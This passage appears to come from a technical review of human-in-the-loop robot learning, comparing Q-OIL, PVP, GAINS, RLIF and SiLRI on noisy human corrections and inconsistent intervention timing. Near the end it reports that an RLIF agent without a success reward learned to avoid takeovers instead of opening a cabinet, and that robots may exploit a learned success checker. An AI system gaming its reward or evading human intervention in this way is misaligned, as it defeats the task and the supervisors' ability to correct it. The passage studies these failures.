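The protocol may have encouraged this pattern, because the paper describes participants as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. But the tunnel study found similar behaviour among novices, who reacted when the robot had stopped or was returning to places it had already been, while experienced operators gave it more time to recover. When Jiang and colleagues tested requests for help on a real Spot robot, their participants also watched for slowing, stopping and revisiting.

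Q-OIL turns its finding into a simulated person, the progress-aware model (PAM). PAM compares the current value with the value nine steps earlier. If the value has fallen by more than 0.158, PAM takes over with a probability of about 0.6, and otherwise with a lower probability. A fall from 0.60 to 0.44 is enough, which at γ = 0.99 means the goal is now about 30 steps further away. The fitted threshold therefore detects serious setbacks, such as a dropped object, more than the stalled progress the paper describes.

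The team tested PAM on human data it hadn't been fitted to:

| Model of the person | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Steps in when the robot's action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| PAM | 17.5% | 60.6% |

PAM is about twice as precise as chance, but more than four in five of its predictions are wrong. It was better at predicting which learning methods work with real people. Ranking six methods by final success gave the same order with PAM as with human supervision.

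The other simulated people produced different rankings of the methods. The one that reacts to poor actions favoured HG-DAgger, for example. This is a reason for caution about the experiments on AIM and PVP4Real, whose simulated experts stepped in when the agent's action was too different from their own. The methods might have ranked differently with real supervisors.

### What bad corrections do to value labels

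PVP always labels the human action +1 and the replaced action −1. If the human action is better in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, between 30% and 48% of these pairs are labeled the wrong way round.

Random mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose a person and an agent repeatedly choose between the same two actions in the same state, and always choose differently. With the label loss alone, each action's value settles at the average of its labels. If the person is right 69.9% of the time, the better action settles at 0.40 and the worse one at −0.40. At 51.8%, the values are 0.04 and −0.04. The ranking is still correct, but the gap is only 0.08 instead of PVP's intended 2, so a small error elsewhere in the network could reverse the ranking.

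Consistent mistakes don't cancel out. If a driver always brakes where steering would be better, braking gets +1 every time, and more corrections only reinforce the critic's error.

These percentages don't measure how bad the mistakes were, though. A correction that reaches the goal one step later than the robot's action counts as a loss, just like one that knocks the object off the table. The corrections also came from people moving an arm with a 3D mouse, which is much less familiar than driving. The human drivers in PVP's MetaDrive experiment reached their destination 97% of the time, so their corrections were probably better than these. Scoring recorded driving takeovers with a reference critic would show whether they were, at least in a simulator.

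### How Q-OIL keeps the bonus in place

Q-OIL adds a small bonus to the reward for each human step. An ordinary critic would carry that bonus back to the mistakes that led to the takeover, so Q-OIL trains two critics with different targets:

task critic's target = r + γ · Q_task(s′,a′)

optimistic critic's target = r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′,a′)

The bonus is zero on the agent's own steps. The actor learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic values highly, but the targets for both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. A light cloning term also pulls the actor towards the human action.

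In the earlier A-B-C example, the agent holds its lane at A and B, and a person takes over at C and steers left. Suppose passing the van now earns a task reward of 1, the bonus is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Once the actor has learned to steer left at C, the values are:

| Critic | Hold lane at A | Hold lane at B | Steer left at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic with the bonus | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Q-OIL's task critic | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
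| Q-OIL's optimistic critic | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

With one critic, the bonus raises the values at A and B by half, but with two critics it affects only the value at C. It also can't build up over a long takeover, because each human step gets its own bonus but none of the later ones. The agent therefore gains nothing by keeping the person in control for longer.

However, the two critics don't stop the task reward from propagating back. Holding the lane at B still has a value of 0.90 because the rescue at C succeeded. If changing lanes at B would have passed the van just as quickly, it also has a value of 0.90, so the values give no basis for choosing it over a late swerve.

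The default bonus of 0.025 offsets about three steps of delay at a value of 0.80 and γ = 0.99, so the actor will try a human action that seems slightly slow but not one that seems much worse. A bonus this small suits corrections that are right a little more often than they are wrong.

According to the paper, the bonus fades as takeovers become rarer, leaving no lasting bias. This is plausible for actions the agent adopts. If the person has steered left at C ten times and the agent ninety times, the average bonus for that action is a tenth of its original size. But an action that only the person took keeps its full bonus as long as its records stay in the buffer.

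### Tests of the two critics

The team first tried the idea on a 20 × 20 grid, where an agent had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal while a noisy expert sometimes took over. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal, and the agent reached it.

In the ablation on the Robomimic tasks, a larger bonus hurt only the single-critic version. This is the best evidence that the leak does real damage in a neural network, because the two versions differ only in where the bonus can go. With a bonus of zero, Q-OIL is the same as BC+RL, a baseline that combines cloning of human actions with ordinary reinforcement learning.

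### Results with simulated and real people

In the main simulated comparison, PAM determined when to intervene, and a half-trained policy that succeeded about 50–70% of the time supplied the corrections. Q-OIL learned faster than the baselines and reached higher success rates on all three Robomimic tasks, with the largest lead when the corrections were worst. Most methods, including HG-DAgger, did well with a perfect corrector, so the choice of method matters less when the corrector is very good.

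The same team designed PAM and Q-OIL around the same findings, which makes the tests with real people more convincing. Four participants each trained six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The runs were short, with 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. Q-OIL had the highest success and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger learned something useful, but HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in that many steps.

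With real people, RLIF worked for its inventors' operator on a real robot arm but not for the Q-OIL participants, perhaps because their runs were so short.

PVP is on the paper's list of baselines, but the four participants didn't train it. They trained Q-OIL with and without cloning, BC+RL, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. The check of PAM's ranking used the same six methods, and the two-armed robot tests described below also left out PVP. The four participants' results therefore provide no evidence that Q-OIL beats PVP, and PAM's perfect ranking doesn't show that it would predict PVP's results correctly.

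One person supervised a real Franka arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. The paper reports that Q-OIL had 10–50% higher success than the baselines, with almost 30% less human effort. Each test had only 10 to 20 attempts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The team also used Q-OIL on a two-armed robot to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They fine-tuned the model on 25 demonstrations per task, froze it and trained a small second policy to adjust the movements it produced.

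| Task | Measure | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | full success | 0% | 50% |
| | share of steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | full success | 30% | 70% |
| | share of steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

BC+RL is Q-OIL without the bonus, so comparing the two isolates this new part of the method well. Both versions learned the opening step, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube, but they differed on the harder step that followed. The backpack result is strong for a test of 30 attempts. The coffee result is 7 successes out of 10 against 3 out of 10, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much almost one time in five.

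### GAINS and inconsistent timing

Q-OIL deals mainly with poor human actions, but people are also inconsistent about when they step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

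GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. If the same movement sometimes leads to a takeover and sometimes doesn't, its return can vary widely. An ordinary critic learns only the average return, whereas GAINS's two critics each output 25 values that describe the range of likely returns. To limit overestimation, GAINS discards the two highest of these 50 values when it computes each training target.

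During training, the robot samples several possible actions and compares the lower part of each action's range. Suppose one action earns 10 half the time and −1 the other half, and another always earns 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but the average of its lower half is −1, so the robot chooses the second. This makes the robot avoid actions that people sometimes object to, even if they usually allow them.

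A slippery object and an inattentive supervisor can produce the same range of returns, so the range doesn't show why returns vary. GAINS acts more cautiously in both cases and can't identify which step was the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks. It reached 94% success at pushing boxes into place, well ahead of RLIF, HIL-SERL and two other methods, and was also clearly ahead at straightening a rope. On two easier tasks, another method did about as well. People chose when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the corrections, so the results are weak evidence of how well GAINS copes with poor human actions. For the box and rope tasks, where GAINS did best, the team had also used GAINS to train those policies, which may have helped it.

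In the real-robot tests, where people supplied the actions too, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug. It passed a 90% success rate on these tasks within 35 to 60 minutes and completed them faster than the human demonstrations. RLIF did poorly on the USB task, and the team suspects the operator couldn't see the plug well enough to step in at the right time.

The ablations only partly support the emphasis on human inconsistency. On the box task, removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success by 13.4%. GAINS also changes the loss so that the critic learns faster from the large success reward, and removing that change lowered success by 30.7%. Much of GAINS's advantage therefore seems to come from learning better from rare rewards, which would help even if the supervisor were perfectly consistent.

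SiLRI uses inconsistency differently, relaxing imitation where human actions vary. Zhao and colleagues found that, in 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot, people picked it up in much the same way each time but varied more in the parts that needed precision. They report that SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. Good actions can vary too, since a driver may pass the van on either side, but relaxing imitation then does little harm as long as the reward can guide the robot.

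### What if there is no reward?

These methods tolerate bad corrections only because they have a task reward to fall back on. The A-B-C example shows how much Q-OIL depends on that reward. Without the reward for passing the van, the task critic outputs 0 everywhere, so the optimistic critic assigns 0.5 to steering left at C and 0 to holding the lane at A and B. The separation that keeps harmful values from leaking also keeps the useful value at C from propagating back to A and B, and the actor learns little more than it would from cloning. Q-OIL therefore can't replace PVP in a reward-free task.

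RLIF is designed to work without a reward, but having one can still matter. When Zhang and colleagues tested RLIF on opening a cabinet, versions with and without a success reward did about equally well for 3,000 steps. The version without the reward then quickly got worse, as it learned to avoid takeovers instead of opening the cabinet.

But these methods need only a simple reward, a single signal at the end of a successful attempt. Nobody has to decide how many points smooth steering is worth. A success classifier like HIL-SERL's can provide the signal, or the supervisor, who is watching anyway, can press a key. For putting a pen in a bowl, this is little extra work in exchange for protection against bad corrections.

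Judging a robot's behaviour is harder when success is difficult to recognise or covers only part of what people want. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of doing this in *No Free Checker* and found that judgements that were easier to obtain and more frequent tended to be less trustworthy. They also note that a run can pass a check on its final state and still fail the task. A learned success classifier can make mistakes in situations it wasn't trained on, and a robot trained against it may learn to exploit them.

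Driving has the same problem. It is easy to check whether the car arrived, but PVP's cars often arrived after a crash. A reward for arriving would correct driving habits that get the car stuck, but it would do much less about passing cyclists too closely, because the car still arrives.
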